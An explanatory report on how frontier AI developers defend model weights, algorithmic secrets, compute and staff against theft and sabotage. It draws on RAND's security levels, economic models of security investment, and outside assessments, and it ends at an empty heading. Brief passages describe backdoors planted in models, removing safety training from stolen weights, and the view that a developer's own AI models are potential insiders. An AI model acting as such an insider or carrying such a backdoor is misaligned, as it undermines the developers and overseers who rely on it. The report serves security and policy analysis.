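# How AI developers respond to espionage, sabotage and attacks on their compute, sites and staff

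## What AI developers must protect, from whom, and the four ways they can respond

In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room at the company's San Francisco headquarters. Meetings there often dealt with research and product plans, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026). OpenAI, like Anthropic and Google, is a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models. Frontier developers face both espionage and sabotage. In espionage, someone secretly obtains their models, methods or plans for a state or a competitor. Sabotage is deliberate damage by physical, digital or human means. Developers can tighten security, try to deter attackers, keep more things secret, or carry on with development much as before. These responses often interfere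 with each other, which is a large part of why the choice is hard.

### What a developer holds

Training a model produces a very large file of numbers, the model weights, which determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies the file can run the model on suitable hardware without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), illustrates how much a thief could save. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). A thief can also avoid the developer's rules, because anyone who holds the weights can train the safety precautions out of them, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights. The owner keeps the original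 and can go on selling the model, and may never learn that the weights were copied.

An attacker who deletes a model's weights achieves little if the developer keeps another copy. Tampering is more worrying. *AI Integrity* (2026) covers one form of it, the backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and can trigger later. A developer with a backdoored model still has the file and trusts it, and may be shipping it to customers.

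Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models better, are very valuable. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, or nearly a threefold gain each year. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, whereas a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. The developer still knows the method after a theft but loses its lead. Methods are also far easier to steal than weights. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that weights run to terabytes, so nobody can memorise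 them or pass them on in conversation. Experts at RAND's workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, on which today's language models rest, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

Compute means the chips that train and run models, with the buildings, power and cooling they need. The main danger to compute is damage, because nobody can copy a hall of chips. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit facilities of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Six months later AWS was still working on replacing the equipment in the UAE and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). These were general cloud sites in a war zone, and repairs might go faster elsewhere, but the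 case suggests that replacing a destroyed hall takes at least months. Attackers can also act covertly. They can tamper with cables, cooling or power systems before installation, which is one of the methods on IAPS's list, or degrade a system so gradually that the developer wastes compute without knowing why, a possibility that Thiergart raised.

A training run in progress is a separate asset, and it can survive an attack on its data hall if copies are kept elsewhere. Engineers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model from which training can resume. If they save one every three hours and keep it in another city, an attack that destroys the hall sets them back at most three hours of training, plus the time it takes to find other chips. If the only checkpoint was in the same hall, they lose the run. The location of copies mattered in the same way for customers' business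 data in the AWS strikes. Most customers had moved out in time, using backups where they had them, but AWS could not recover data that existed only at the Bahrain site or in one of the three UAE zones. Each off-site checkpoint must also be guarded against theft, because a late checkpoint is nearly a finished model, and RAND lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data among the routes attackers can use.

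Finally, developers must protect their staff, who know their methods and can give attackers access. RAND's catalogue of attacks includes bribing staff, extorting them, and getting an agent hired. Violence or threats against staff can deprive a developer of knowledge that nobody wrote down, and can frighten away colleagues who weren't targeted.

### Who attacks, and how RAND ranks them

A competitor mostly wants models and methods, and may not need to break in to get them. Through distillation, it can train its own model on the outputs of another developer's model, which copies some of the ability without the weights. Criminals want something to sell or hold for ransom. An insider misuses legitimate access, whether out of grievance or on behalf of any of the others. Thiergart argues that developers should now count their own AI models as a new kind of insider. Activists and lone attackers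 may want to stop the work or hurt someone rather than learn anything. A state can want all of these things, and it has intelligence services and sometimes missiles.

RAND turned part of this list into a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, with help from about thirty experts. Each level is defined by the attacks on model weights that a system can likely withstand. The table's middle column summarizes the definitions. The right-hand column gives the size of the operation behind each level's attacks, using figures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint.

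| Level | Attacks the system can likely thwart | Upper limit of such an operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attempts by professional hackers | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with less money but real access |
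| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, with state powers such as intercepting communications |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

The attacker's budget at the highest level is a million times the budget at the lowest. The claim that a system is secure also becomes weaker at higher levels. At SL5, RAND asks only that one could plausibly say the system would hold, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for reaching that level, makes an equally cautious claim.

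The levels rank operations, not kinds of attacker. The leading cyber powers can each run SL4 operations more than 100 times a year, but they reserve SL5 operations for a handful of targets. The level a developer faces from a state therefore depends in large part on how badly the state wants that developer's model. Insiders and crime syndicates share SL3 only because protecting against either costs about the same. RAND built the scale for the theft of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since extended it to methods, and *AI Integrity* has extended it to tampering, with protections matched to SL4 and SL5. Any scale based on skill at stealing is a poor fit for attackers who only want to set fire to an office.

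### Four responses

Security here means hardening, which means making a site, system or organisation harder to penetrate or damage. One of RAND's measures for SL4 is to put the weights behind hardware that limits how fast data can leave. To take round numbers, copying a one-terabyte model through hardware that lets out one megabyte per second would take eleven and a half days of continuous transfer, and somebody should notice in that time. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some called it incredibly useful, and others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

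Deterrence aims at the attacker's decision. A calculating attacker goes ahead when

p × G > C + q × L

where p is the chance that the attack succeeds, G what success is worth, C the cost of trying, q the chance that someone identifies and punishes the attacker, and L the loss that the punishment inflicts. Deterrence by denial lowers p or raises C, so that the attack looks likely to fail or not worth the effort. Since the Iranian strikes, for instance, the UAE has considered dispersing a planned AI data-centre project and using underground and blast-resistant structures, according to a Reuters report in The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Deterrence by punishment raises q or L. The charge in the OpenAI case carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, which future insiders may bear in mind.

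Denial overlaps heavily with security, and the same wall can serve both. It can stop intruders whether or not they know about it, but it deters only those who do. Punishment depends on having something to threaten and on attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack with enough confidence to act. A company can dismiss an employee, sue a rival or call the police, but it has very little to threaten a foreign intelligence service with, so any punishment for the attackers at the top of RAND's scale has to come from a government. The inequality also applies only if the attacker makes the calculation, and a lone attacker who already expects to go to prison may not.

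Secrecy limits how many people know sensitive information. A developer can keep information from outsiders by not publishing its methods or by concealing the details of its defences. Within the company, compartmentalisation changes daily work by giving each person only the information their own task needs. If one team knows how the company selects its training data and another knows how it sets up the training itself, a spy who bribes a single engineer learns only part of the method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation the central principle for protecting methods, and apply it more strictly at each level.

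The fourth response is to continue development at the same pace, which can include moving the work somewhere safer. After the first strikes in March, AWS advised customers in Bahrain to move their computing to other regions, and most had done so before further damage in April took the whole Bahrain region out of service. A frontier developer could similarly resume training from a checkpoint in another country, if it can find enough available chips there. Pausing, by contrast, means stopping training or holding back a model until the developer's protection has caught up. During a pause the developer creates nothing new to steal, but it still has to guard its existing weights and methods, and competitors can keep working.

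### Where the responses conflict

Secrecy slows research, because a researcher who cannot see what another team tried may well spend a month repeating its failed experiment. Even Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry group that wants American developers to be able to reach SL5, the highest security level, said that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret US government programmes would cause a prohibitive loss of productivity in the AI industry. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when protecting methods than when protecting weights. A company can lock a weights file away in one place, but ideas are spread across conversations and documents, and protecting them at the higher security levels may mean isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on travel.

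Hardening competes with development for the same machines and people, including the engineers needed to rebuild access controls. At SL5, RAND would forbid staff to connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault in a running product. RAND also expected some of the top measures to take years, so a short pause would probably not be long enough to complete them. It would be sensible to start the slow measures early and in parallel with development, as RAND suggests, but developers would then have to pay for them long before anyone could be sure they were necessary. Companies may not spend enough because, as IAPS points out, a breach also harms national security and other firms, and the breached company does not bear those harms.

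Secrecy and denial can also conflict. Hiding defences makes them harder to study and get around, but they can't deter an attacker who doesn't know about them.

### What anyone can know about this

The evidence on how developers choose comes from theory, from outside assessments of their security, from case reports, from the companies' own documents, from law, and from the history of nuclear and other high-stakes programmes. Much of it leans the same way, because successful spying seldom comes to light. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national-security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Counting known cases therefore gives too low a figure, and probably lowest for the most skilled attackers. (History should suffer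 less from this, since governments open some of their archives in the end.)

Companies also control much of what outsiders learn about attacks. IAPS reports that OpenAI did not notify the authorities after a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone and had no link to a foreign government. In the recorder case, the criminal complaint did not name the company, and OpenAI identified itself, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The company said it had no indications that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. That statement reflects what OpenAI had found by then and does not establish that nothing was taken. Companies have much less choice about disclosing a drone strike that knocks banking services offline, so public records probably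 overstate how common destruction is relative to theft.

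## Theory: when slowing down to improve security pays for a private developer

A developer that stops work to improve its security is certain to lose part of its lead, but it reduces the chance of losing all of it to theft. Whether this is worthwhile depends on a few quantities that can be combined in one inequality, and on whom the theft would harm.

### The longest delay that pays

Let L be the developer's lead over a rival, in months. (In the attacker's calculation earlier, L was the loss from punishment. From here on it is the lead.) If the developer carries on as before, the chance of a theft that erases the lead is p0. Hardening delays the work by d months and cuts the chance to p1. On average the developer keeps (1 − p1)(L − d) months of lead if it hardens and (1 − p0)L months if it doesn't, so hardening pays when

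(1 − p1)(L − d) > (1 − p0)L

which rearranges to

d < L(p0 − p1)/(1 − p1)

For example, a developer with a six-month lead and a 50% chance of losing it to theft has an expected lead of three months. If a hardening programme cuts the chance of theft to 20%, it is worthwhile only if it delays the developer by less than 2.25 months. At exactly that delay, the developer has an 80% chance of keeping a 3.75-month lead, which also averages three months. A two-month programme would therefore be worthwhile, but a three-month one would not.

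These numbers and those in the table below are illustrative. Nobody can determine p0 from the public record. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but the record would look the same if a skilled thief had stolen some.

A theft may also erase only part of a lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that operations less ambitious than stealing weights can still erase a substantial part of a leader's advantage. If a theft erases a share s of the lead, the limit becomes Ls(p0 − p1)/(1 − s × p1).

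| Case | Lead | Chance of theft, before and after hardening | Share of lead lost in a theft | Longest delay that pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 6 months | 50%, 20% | All | 2.25 months |
| Thin lead | 2 months | 50%, 20% | All | 0.75 months |
| Badly exposed developer | 6 months | 90%, 60% | All | 4.5 months |
| Weak hardening | 6 months | 50%, 45% | All | About 0.5 months |
| Partial loss | 6 months | 50%, 20% | Half | 1 month |

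The badly exposed developer can justify twice the delay of the developer in the starting example, even though both cut their risk by 30 percentage points. Its chance of keeping its lead rises from one in ten to four in ten, so it benefits from slowing down even if the delay uses up most of that lead.

The limit also shrinks in proportion to the lead, so a developer that is level with its rival has no reason to pause on this calculation. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues, describes a similar pressure. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that in this model each firm picks a level of safety, cutting safety raises its chance of winning, and each cut encourages the others to cut too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support. It tested whether people choosing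 between safe and unsafe development respond mainly to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position in the race, and, as its title indicates, the main influence was their position. The experiment was about safe development in general, though, and a firm has a selfish reason to protect its lead from thieves that it may not have for other precautions.

The inequality leaves out several factors, some favoring hardening and others favoring carrying on. It treats hardening only as delay, but a developer can do much of the work alongside model development by spending money and assigning engineers to it. It counts one theft and one lead, although a good access system also protects later models. It also assumes that a stolen lead is lost permanently, but a developer that improves its models faster than the thief does will pull ahead again, which makes carrying on a better choice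 than the inequality suggests.

### When the thief is a foreign state and the rival is at home

The rival who gains from a delay and the thief who gains from a breach will often be different parties, though so far they have been the same. Suppose a developer in the United States worries about a foreign intelligence service, while its customers could switch to another American company. The developer loses as much from a delay as before, because the domestic competitor gains a month on it for every month of delay. But it loses much less from a theft, since few of its customers would buy access to the foreign state's copy.

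If the theft destroys a fifth of the lead's value to the developer and the other numbers stay the same, the longest worthwhile delay falls from 2.25 months to 0.375 months, or about eleven days.

The calculation is different for the country. If the foreign state is also six months behind and a theft would wipe out that whole gap, a delay of up to 2.25 months is worth accepting. A longer delay may be worth accepting if the domestic competitor is itself hard to steal from, because the competitor keeps working and the national lead shrinks by less than the delay. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts the possible national loss at years of technological advantage. For a two-year lead, the same formula would justify a delay of up to nine months.

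Any hardening programme that takes more than eleven days and less than 2.25 months would therefore benefit the country but hurt the firm. A fully informed board considering only its company's interests would reject it. This is why the theory predicts too little security, and better information about the threat would not by itself solve the problem.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the incentive to race into discounting (a preference for earlier rewards), harm that falls on others, and the contest with rivals. An agreement among developers to slow down together would address the contest with rivals but not the harm to others. Even a developer with no competitors would underprotect its weights if most of the damage from a theft fell on the public.

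### How much to spend

The inequality judges one package of measures, to take or leave. Many security measures come in smaller pieces, and then a firm needs to know when to stop buying them. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out a rule for this. In their model, an attack on a firm's information succeeds with probability v if the firm spends nothing more on protection. Spending z dollars lowers that probability to S(z, v). Let K be the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks. The net benefit of spending is

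[v − S(z, v)] × K − z

and the firm should go on spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss.

In one of their cases, a successful attack would cost the firm $400,000 (K), and its system is so weak that any attack succeeds. The first $100,000 of security spending cuts the chance that an attack succeeds from 100% to 50%, which saves an expected $200,000. The next $100,000 cuts it only to about 33% and saves about $67,000, less than it costs. The firm should therefore spend $100,000, a quarter of its expected loss, and accept a 50% chance that an attack succeeds.

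Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of the function S, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss the firm would expect if it spent nothing. The reason is easiest to see when each dollar removes the same fraction, k, of the remaining risk. If x is k multiplied by the expected loss, the best spending as a share of that loss is ln(x)/x, which never exceeds 1/e. At that peak, the firm spends 37% of the expected loss and leaves 37% of the original risk in place. The ceiling applies to the expected loss, not the worst case, so a developer that sees a 10% chance of losing $10 billion has an expected loss of $1 billion and a ceiling of about $370 million.

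In one of the two families, very vulnerable information isn't worth protecting. Gordon and Loeb's example is a planned sale of part of a company, which so many people could leak that monitoring them all would cost too much. A training method that hundreds of researchers use every day may be similar. A developer that followed this reasoning would guard the weights file and mostly give up on protecting ideas, even though the ideas may be worth more to a thief.

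The assumptions behind the 37% figure fit frontier developers badly. The model assumes that the firm makes a single decision at one point in time, is risk-neutral, and already has enough security that further measures carry no fixed costs. Moving weights onto an isolated network does carry fixed costs, because a partly isolated network protects very little. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that fixed costs raise the share a firm should spend, and that if these costs are large enough the firm should spend nothing. They also exclude national assets and catastrophic losses from the model, which leaves out much of what worries governments about stolen weights.

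Economists have argued over how general the ceiling is. Willemson challenged it at a workshop in 2006, according to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Cost-Benefits, Incentives, and Knowing What to Do* (2006). Baryshnikov (2012) proved that it holds in a generalised version of the model, according to *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024). For AI developers, a bigger weakness is the model's assumption that the chance of an attack stays fixed whatever the firm does. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who weighs costs against gains. A rational defender may then spend as much as the entire potential loss, and the best amount can jump between everything and nothing as the system's initial vulnerability changes.

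Gordon and colleagues extended the original model in 2015 to cover harm to others. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* reports their finding that counting this harm raises the best level of security spending by at most 37% of the expected harm. Suppose a developer expects to lose $1 billion from theft and the rest of its country expects to lose $9 billion. The best level of spending is then at most about $0.37 billion if the developer counts only its own losses, and at most about $3.7 billion if it counts everyone's.

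### When one developer's security depends on another's

If two developers have found the same training method, a thief needs to steal it from only one of them. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) analyses this kind of dependence using airline baggage. An airline that screens its own bags can still take on a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't screen.

In an example with two airlines, one that doesn't screen its own bags faces a 20% chance that a bomb in them explodes. If the other airline doesn't screen, there is also a 10% chance of a bomb in a transferred bag. An explosion costs 1,000 and screening costs 185. When the other airline screens, screening one's own bags removes an expected loss of 200, which is more than it costs. When the other airline doesn't, the benefit drops to 180, less than the cost, because one time in ten a transferred bomb would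 destroy the plane anyway. Each airline therefore screens only if it expects the other to. Both may end up not screening, at an expected cost of 280 each, although both would be better off paying 185 to screen.

If one airline could credibly promise to screen bags, the other would screen too, because screening would then be in its own interest. A subsidy of slightly more than 5 would also work, because it would bring the price below 180 and make screening worthwhile whatever the other airline did. Kunreuther and Heal also suggest that an industry association could require screening and let members refuse bags from airlines outside it. Frontier developers could do something similar by adopting a common security standard and sharing sensitive work only with companies that meet it.

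The incentive weakens further on a network where one infected computer can infect all the rest. Kunreuther and Heal show that the benefit of protecting one's own machine falls towards zero as the number of unprotected machines grows. There are only a handful of frontier developers, but they have many suppliers and contractors, some of which probably serve several developers.

One party's protection can make its neighbours less safe, as when a visible burglar alarm sends the burglar next door. Hidden protection can make them safer. Kunreuther and Heal cite research on LoJack, a car-tracking device that thieves cannot see. Its buyers received less than a tenth of its total benefit because it made stealing any car riskier. In *The Adversarial Discount*, Bono (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI-assisted cyberattacks and expects firms to overspend on private defences that only redirect attackers,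 and to underspend on pooling the signals that would help everyone detect them. If that is right, developers could spend enough on security in total but too little on pooling signals, the most useful part.

Developers could also slow down together to avoid falling behind each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that try to sustain a joint slowdown when each can see only what the other has released. The longer a firm's public releases lag behind its internal capabilities, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to cheat. Secrecy adopted against spies could lengthen that lag, so it may make a joint slowdown harder to sustain.

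### Why a firm can deny but hardly punish

Better security may also persuade some attackers not to try. *Deterrence and Defense* (Snyder, 1961) defines deterrence broadly, as depending on everything the other side expects to gain or lose, including rewards for holding back and damage to its moral standing. It distinguishes this from the narrower meaning of threatening a military response to military aggression. *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (Nye, 2017) uses the broad meaning and lists four means of deterrence: punishment, denial, norms, and entanglement, in which an attack would also hurt the attacker because the two sides depend on each other. Norms and entanglement work mostly between countries, and one company can do little to create either.

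Denial suits a firm best because it works without anyone knowing who the attacker is, but Nye expects at least some operations by a major power's military or intelligence agencies to get through most defences. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) examines a defender who moves first, by paying to find and repair flaws, and an attacker who then decides whether to strike. If either finding or repairing flaws is cheap enough, the defender does best to invest until attack is unprofitable. At intermediate costs, the defender still does best to invest in both, even though this does not deter the attacker. In one such case, the attacker succeeds a third of the time, but the investment cuts the expected time the system spends compromised from 0.5 to about 0.2 units.

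Punishment first requires attribution. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes this as gradual work at several levels, from how the intruder got in to who ordered the operation and why, with uncertainty usually growing at each level. Companies do much of this work, and they published the most detailed public reports that Rid and Buchanan found. But Rid and Buchanan conclude that only states have the resources to attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty. Early guesses can be badly wrong. Nye recalls that many people blamed Russia for the theft of 76 million addresses from JPMorgan Chase, until the US Justice Department identified a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American.

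An insider is much easier to identify, because the company has access logs, office cameras and a payroll, and it can act on what it finds the same day.

Even a developer that knows who stole its files is not allowed to break into the thief's computers to delete them. American law treats that as unauthorised access, which is a crime even when the computers belong to a thief. Deleting the files would probably achieve little anyway, since a competent thief makes copies. Global Security Review reports that legal uncertainty makes companies reluctant to use many of the more active defences. Prosecutors can do more, but they have their own priorities. In 2014 the US Justice Department charged five officers of a Chinese military unit with hacking, 15 months after a private company, Mandiant, had published a more detailed report on the same unit. Officers who stay in China are unlikely to face trial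 in an American court.

A developer still has four ways to impose some cost on an attacker:

- It can sue. This works best against a competitor with assets and customers in the same country.
- It can refer the case to the police, as happens with insiders. The company then gives up control over timing and over how much comes out in court.
- It can publish what it knows. After Mandiant's report in February 2013, Rid and Buchanan write, the Chinese unit's activity stopped for 41 days and stayed below normal until nearly 160 days after the exposure. Publishing can also bring retaliation, and the next month prolonged attacks from China nearly overwhelmed Mandiant's websites.
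- It can make the stolen material or the attacker's tools less useful. Nye notes that a victim who discloses the attacker's code, so that others can patch the flaws it exploits, may destroy an expensive weapon without ever learning whose it was. For weights, *AI Security Priorities* proposes purpose-built hardware that keeps them inside a protected device.

States can threaten each other with more than a private developer can, up to sabotaging a rival's AI projects. The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* argues that a threat of punishment combined with effective defence can change how even a major intelligence agency weighs an attack.

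### What would prove these predictions wrong

The clearest counterexample would be a developer with a small lead that paused for months to improve its security while domestic competitors kept going, though no law or large customer required it to. A single case might have a special explanation, such as fear of regulation or a chief executive who cares about the public harm. Several such cases would mean that developers regularly consider factors the inequality leaves out. Whether any of the announced slowdowns fit this description depends on details in the companies' own accounts.

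If developers do neglect harm to others, we would also expect them to protect themselves better against criminals and insiders than against foreign states. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* provides weak support for this. It says that some developers commit to securing weights against crime syndicates and insider threats, while others make no public security commitments. But the strongest measures take years, so developers might lack them even if they badly wanted them. Subsidies would provide a better test. If a government fully compensated developers for the expense and delay of a measure and they still declined it, the split between private and public losses could not be the reason.

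Kunreuther and Heal's model implies that similar companies facing similar risks end up either all protected or all unprotected. In their example, the two airlines' screening costs would have to differ by at least 20 for one to screen while the other did not. If AI developers with similar costs showed a wide and lasting gap in security, that would be evidence against applying the model to them. If developers spent heavily on visible defences but neglected shared detection, that would favour Bono's account over a simple prediction of too little security.

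The claim that firms can hardly punish states would be wrong if a company's lawsuit or public exposure kept a state intelligence service away for years. Mandiant's report, an unusually prominent attempt at such exposure, reduced one unit's activity for about five months.

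## Outside assessments of how well AI developers are protected

Whether stronger security is worthwhile depends on how likely a theft is, which outsiders cannot measure directly. Several groups have studied the question indirectly by interviewing security staff, asking experts to rate possible attacks, or checking whether existing security standards suit AI data centres. None has published the results of a trial break-in at a named developer.

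### How RAND built its scale

RAND based its SL1 to SL5 scale mainly on interviews with 32 people. Fourteen worked for frontier developers, including eight senior security staff, and four more had previously worked for such developers. The rest came from government, the security industry and the study of insider threats.

Besides grading attackers, the researchers listed 38 routes to a model's weights. A route made the list if they found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret. Some routes need little skill. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. The program's vendor had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier. Side-channel attacks are much harder. The attacker works out secrets such as encryption keys by measuring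 the power a machine draws or the radio waves it gives off.

The experts scored from 1 (low) to 5 (high) how feasible each route was for each grade of attacker, assuming the victim was an average technology company with basic defences. If a route scored above 1 for some grade, RAND put the measures against it into the lowest level meant to stop that grade. Eight routes scored 1 for everyone up to crime syndicates and insiders but higher for states, so a company that plans only for criminals could miss them. The overview tables for the five levels list roughly 160 measures, a few of which reappear in stricter form at higher levels.

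SL5 includes everything from the lower levels and keeps the weights on a completely isolated network except when the model is serving customers. Someone would supervise every person who enters. Hardware and software would have to come from the developer itself or an extremely reliable supplier. SL5 calls for eight independent layers of security, compared with two at SL3. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that developing and installing the missing measures might take about five years.

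The scores are expert opinions, and most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. RAND describes the results as a rough centre of opinion rather than a true average. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the defences against states. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The scale is therefore least reliable at its highest levels, which governments most want to use.

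For their later report on methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted twenty experts through a workshop in May 2025 and listed 44 routes. The experts judged that even amateurs could feasibly use several of these, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees who talk. Each expert gave yes-or-no ratings, which the researchers combined into a five-point scale, so small differences between scores mean little.

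### Where developers stand on the scale

RAND did not rate any company on its scale, but it listed eight urgent steps that developers had not fully taken, such as reducing the number of people who can access the weights and hiring outsiders to simulate realistic attacks. Most of the steps were feasible within about a year.

In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. She thought a few might have started on SL4 and some were much further behind, but said that nobody had stated the answer publicly. A year later, the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier developers at roughly SL3. It cites Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which describes one SL4 measure, allowing machines to run only approved programs. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave, but through network controls rather than the hardware that SL4 requires.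 OpenAI has published less detail.

The difference between the two estimates could reflect a year of modest progress, or just two people's different guesses. The essay doesn't explain how it reached SL3 for the industry as a whole. It also describes a low baseline of security at Anthropic, citing lapses in spring 2026 that include unauthorised users reaching a restricted model through a contractor's access. This is hard to reconcile with an SL3 rating. One company can have SL4 controls in one place and SL2 controls in another, and RAND warns that strength against one type of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere. An average level is therefore a poor guide to whether a thief would succeed.

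Both estimates imply that developers could not reliably stop a leading state. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is better evidence for this, because it treats SL5 as a goal for 2028 or 2029 and its contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer. Contributors did not necessarily endorse everything in it, but they would be unlikely to spend time planning for a level their companies had already reached.

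### Claims about the data centres

In April 2025, Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on the security implications of AI, concluded that all of the top AI data centres were vulnerable to theft and sabotage. According to Perrigo's TIME article, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, they worked for a year, spoke to national-security officials and data-centre operators, and visited one data centre with former US special forces who specialise in cyberespionage.

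They made three kinds of claim:

- **Incidents.** Attackers had stolen intellectual property from one AI data centre. At another, they had gone after a component whose loss would have shut the whole site for months.
- **Parts.** China makes most or all of the supply of many critical components, often with waiting times of years, and could delay replacements after an attack. One kind of attack costing as little as $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year.
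- **Insiders' accounts.** A former OpenAI researcher described two weaknesses that would let a state steal weights. Someone had reported one of them on the company's internal chat system, and it stayed open for months.

Outsiders can check very little of this. The Harrises did not name the companies, the site or the component, and TIME saw a version with the details of the $20,000 attack removed. The Harrises say the full version circulated inside the White House, so officials may be able to judge it better. OpenAI replied that it wasn't clear what the claims referred to, that they appeared outdated, and that a board committee oversees its security programme. Outsiders can't easily check that reply either. Greg Allen, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that Chinese intelligence services far outmatch the defences of American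 AI firms. His comment supports the general worry but does not confirm any of the incidents.

One visit and a set of confidential conversations cannot establish that every data centre is vulnerable. If the $20,000 figure is right, China is far from the only attacker to worry about, because on RAND's scale, that budget is well within the means of a criminal gang.

The dependence on Chinese parts is easier to verify. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) names Chinese companies that supply circuit boards, optical transceivers and liquid-cooling equipment to American technology companies. IAPS also recommends moving the supply of key components to more trusted countries. Buying a part from China does not show that anyone has tampered with it. The Harrises predicted that waiting times for Chinese parts would lengthen mysteriously as China diverted parts to its own sites.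 Longer waits would be a weak warning sign, because a building boom also causes them.

IAPS drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security and concluded that AI data centres are not on track to withstand attacks by advanced states. It also thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side-channel attacks. That judgement is cautious and reasonable, but IAPS notes that independent researchers struggle to study the problem because chip designs are secret.

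The American Security Project, a think tank, produced its assessment with graduate researchers at Columbia University, relying heavily on published surveys, official reports and news. The assessment emphasises physical threats. In one survey it cites, 61% of professionals named physical security as a leading threat to US data centres, up from 40% in 2024. No federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data centre. Operators often don't have to report intrusions, so nobody knows how common they are, and the survey measures only professionals' concerns.

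It focuses mainly on keeping government services running, so it recommends spare capacity and duplicate systems at distant sites. These help against bombs and power cuts, but every duplicate that holds a developer's weights is another place to steal them from. It also estimates that the sector needs an extra $2 billion for cyber and physical defences by 2030. RAND's scale assumes a state might spend up to $1 billion on a single top-priority operation, so $2 billion across the whole sector could hardly pay for SL5.

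### Standards written for other buildings

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) explains why a security certificate would be weak evidence that an AI developer is well protected. The think tank reviewed the most widely used standards, including ISO 27001 and SOC 2, which many technology companies cite, and found that they were not designed for AI training.

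Conventional defences mainly inspect traffic entering and leaving a data centre. In a training cluster, huge volumes of data move between chips inside the building, where there are no equivalent inspection points and standard monitoring tools may not keep up. The systems that manage the machines are another weak spot, because an attacker who controls them can spread across the cluster. Existing standards also do too little to protect checkpoints. Even when staff detect an intruder, they may hesitate to shut down the cluster because doing so wastes expensive computing time.

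The foundation still considers the ordinary standards a necessary base and recommends adding AI-specific requirements to them. It reviewed documents but did not inspect sites, and it covered only data centres that train frontier models and have a single owner and a single user. Rented or shared sites are probably harder to secure.

Official work on the gap has started. NIST (2026), the US government's standards institute, scheduled talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework for a workshop on AI data-centre security. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that NIST had also released a draft analysis of threats and gaps by early August. Auditors can certify little against a draft, so for now outsiders depend heavily on what developers choose to disclose.

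### The plan to reach SL5

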